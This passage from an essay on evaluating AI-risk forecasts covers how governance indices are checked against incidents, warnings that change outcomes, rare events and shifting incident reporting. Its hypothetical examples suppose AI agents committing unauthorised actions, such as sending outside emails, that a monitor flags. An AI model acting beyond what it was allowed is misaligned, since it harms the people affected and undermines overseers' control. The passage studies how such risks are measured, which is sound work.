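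The closest attempts check tools against something other than future events. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) compares its scores with how often official texts, including the EU AI Act, mention matters such as auditing and documentation. The correlations were 0.21 for its readiness score and 0.40 for its gap score, but they only show how closely the scores match the wording of documents. The paper also lists comparison with audit findings, disclosed incidents and penalties as a way to test the scores, which would be much more informative.

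*GPS-Bench* (2026) retrospectively tested a governance codebook against 26 reports from the AI Incident Database. The codebook's label for the type of governance pathway was right about as often as always guessing the most common answer (38.5%). Its label for the main bottleneck did worse than that. Without this baseline, it would be hard to see how weak the result was.

Some indices are not meant to predict outcomes. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) tracks how far countries have moved from promises about AI to concrete action. It can do that well without forecasting incidents, but it would need to forecast them if its publishers claimed that countries with higher scores were safer.

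Anyone who wants to test an index this way must first decide what a good score should predict. A country with strong AI laws may fine more companies than one with no regulator, so a high score could predict more enforcement, not less. Large companies also tend to have more incidents because more people use their products. A sensible baseline would predict next year's incidents from this year's incidents or the number of users, and the index would have to improve that prediction.

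Small samples are another obstacle. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so its grades would need a rank correlation of about 0.6 with later incident rates before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Warnings that change the outcome

If people act on a forecast, they may prevent what it predicted. Suppose the invented monitor's team warns in June that the monitor will flag 4.5% of July's transcripts. The company responds by requiring approval for all outside emails, and the monitor flags only 2%. The forecast then scores badly under the scoring rule, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the approval requirement.

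Mengesha and colleagues face the same difficulty. They note that a change from Escalating to Mitigating may be a sign that an intervention worked, but someone scoring the earlier label as a forecast would count that change as an error.

Deployment simulation has a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues intend their forecasts to inform the decision to release a model. If a forecast is alarming enough, the company will fix the model or hold it back, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. The forecasts that are scored will therefore mostly be reassuring ones, and a good record on those could be little help in judging how far to trust an alarming one.

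A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If a company gets a failing grade for safety, journalists may examine it more closely and report incidents they would otherwise have missed. The incident count then rises even if the company behaves as before.

The most reliable solution is to warn only some people, chosen at random. Suppose the monitor's team predicts that half of 40 groups of agents will commit an unauthorised action next month. It warns the managers of 20 randomly chosen groups and seals the forecast for the other 20. Ten of the unwarned groups then have a violation, compared with four of the warned ones. The forecast was about right for the unwarned groups, and the difference suggests that the warnings helped. If the team had warned everyone, it would have seen violations in about eight of the 40 groups and concluded that its forecast was far too high.

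It would be wrong to withhold a warning about a serious harm. In such cases, the team can make a conditional forecast, such as "4.5% if the approval rules stay as they are", and score it only if the condition holds. It should also log every change people make in response to the warning, so that readers can see which forecasts no longer had a fair test.

### Rare outcomes and changes in reporting

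The outcomes people most want to predict are often too rare to score predictions reliably. In the audit of the chatbot Ash, clinicians found only six of the 600 conversations relevant. The judge had flagged all six, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%. Ash had given crisis resources to all six users, but Stamatis and colleagues could rule out only a failure rate above about 0.5% of all conversations.

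Forecasts of catastrophes are harder still. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A million real conversations without a failure would also be only weak evidence for a forecast of one in 10 million over a forecast of one in a million. Teams can instead forecast a more common event, such as unauthorised actions that did no damage, but they then have to show that it is connected to the serious harm.

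The way people record harm can also change between the forecast and the outcome. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025, and counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. Someone who compared this report with the previous one could wrongly conclude from the new category alone that AI fraud had surged.

A change in who reports breaches can also produce a misleading fall in the count. Verizon's yearly review of data breaches recorded 117 at large financial firms in one edition and 50 in the next, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects random variation and a different set of contributors. If so, a forecaster who had predicted fewer breaches at large firms would have been right by accident.

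Public incident databases depend on what journalists cover and volunteers submit. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyses 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, describes them as a sample of publicly visible failures rather than a full count. A forecast that the database will record more incidents next year is therefore partly a forecast of how much journalists and volunteers will report.

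A forecaster can reduce the problem by naming one source in advance and keeping a copy of its counting rules. If the source changes its rules, someone can count a sample of the new cases under both sets of rules and adjust the result. Mandatory reports would be a better source, but outsiders could not use them to score a forecast. The EU's AI Act does not require regulators to publish the serious incidents that companies report, and California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't require public disclosure either.
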